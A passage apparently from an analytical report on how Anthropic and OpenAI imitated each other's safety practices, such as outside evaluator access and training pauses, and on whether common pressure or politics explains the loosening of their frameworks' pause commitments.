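There are also signs that companies responded to their rivals. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Altman called this an excellent idea the same day and promised that OpenAI would do it too. Amodei tries to encourage such responses by asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The posts of 30 November are weaker evidence of imitation. OpenAI's post appeared only hours after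 Amodei's, but Pachocki had set out its main idea eight days earlier.

This episode makes it more plausible that common pressure could also have caused the loosening, since it shows that one kind of event can affect several developers within months. But the evidence for a common cause is better in this episode, because the event has a date and people at the companies talk about it. No comparable event precedes the loosening of the pause commitments, though one would be harder to spot because companies take much longer to revise a framework than to stop a training run.

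The pauses also suggest that the political climate alone does not explain the changes to the frameworks. In September President Trump said that a slowdown was unnecessary and would endanger America's lead over China, according to Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*. OpenAI paused training the same month, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. Political opposition may still discourage a company from promising in writing to pause, since a standing promise is a more visible target than a delay of a few weeks.
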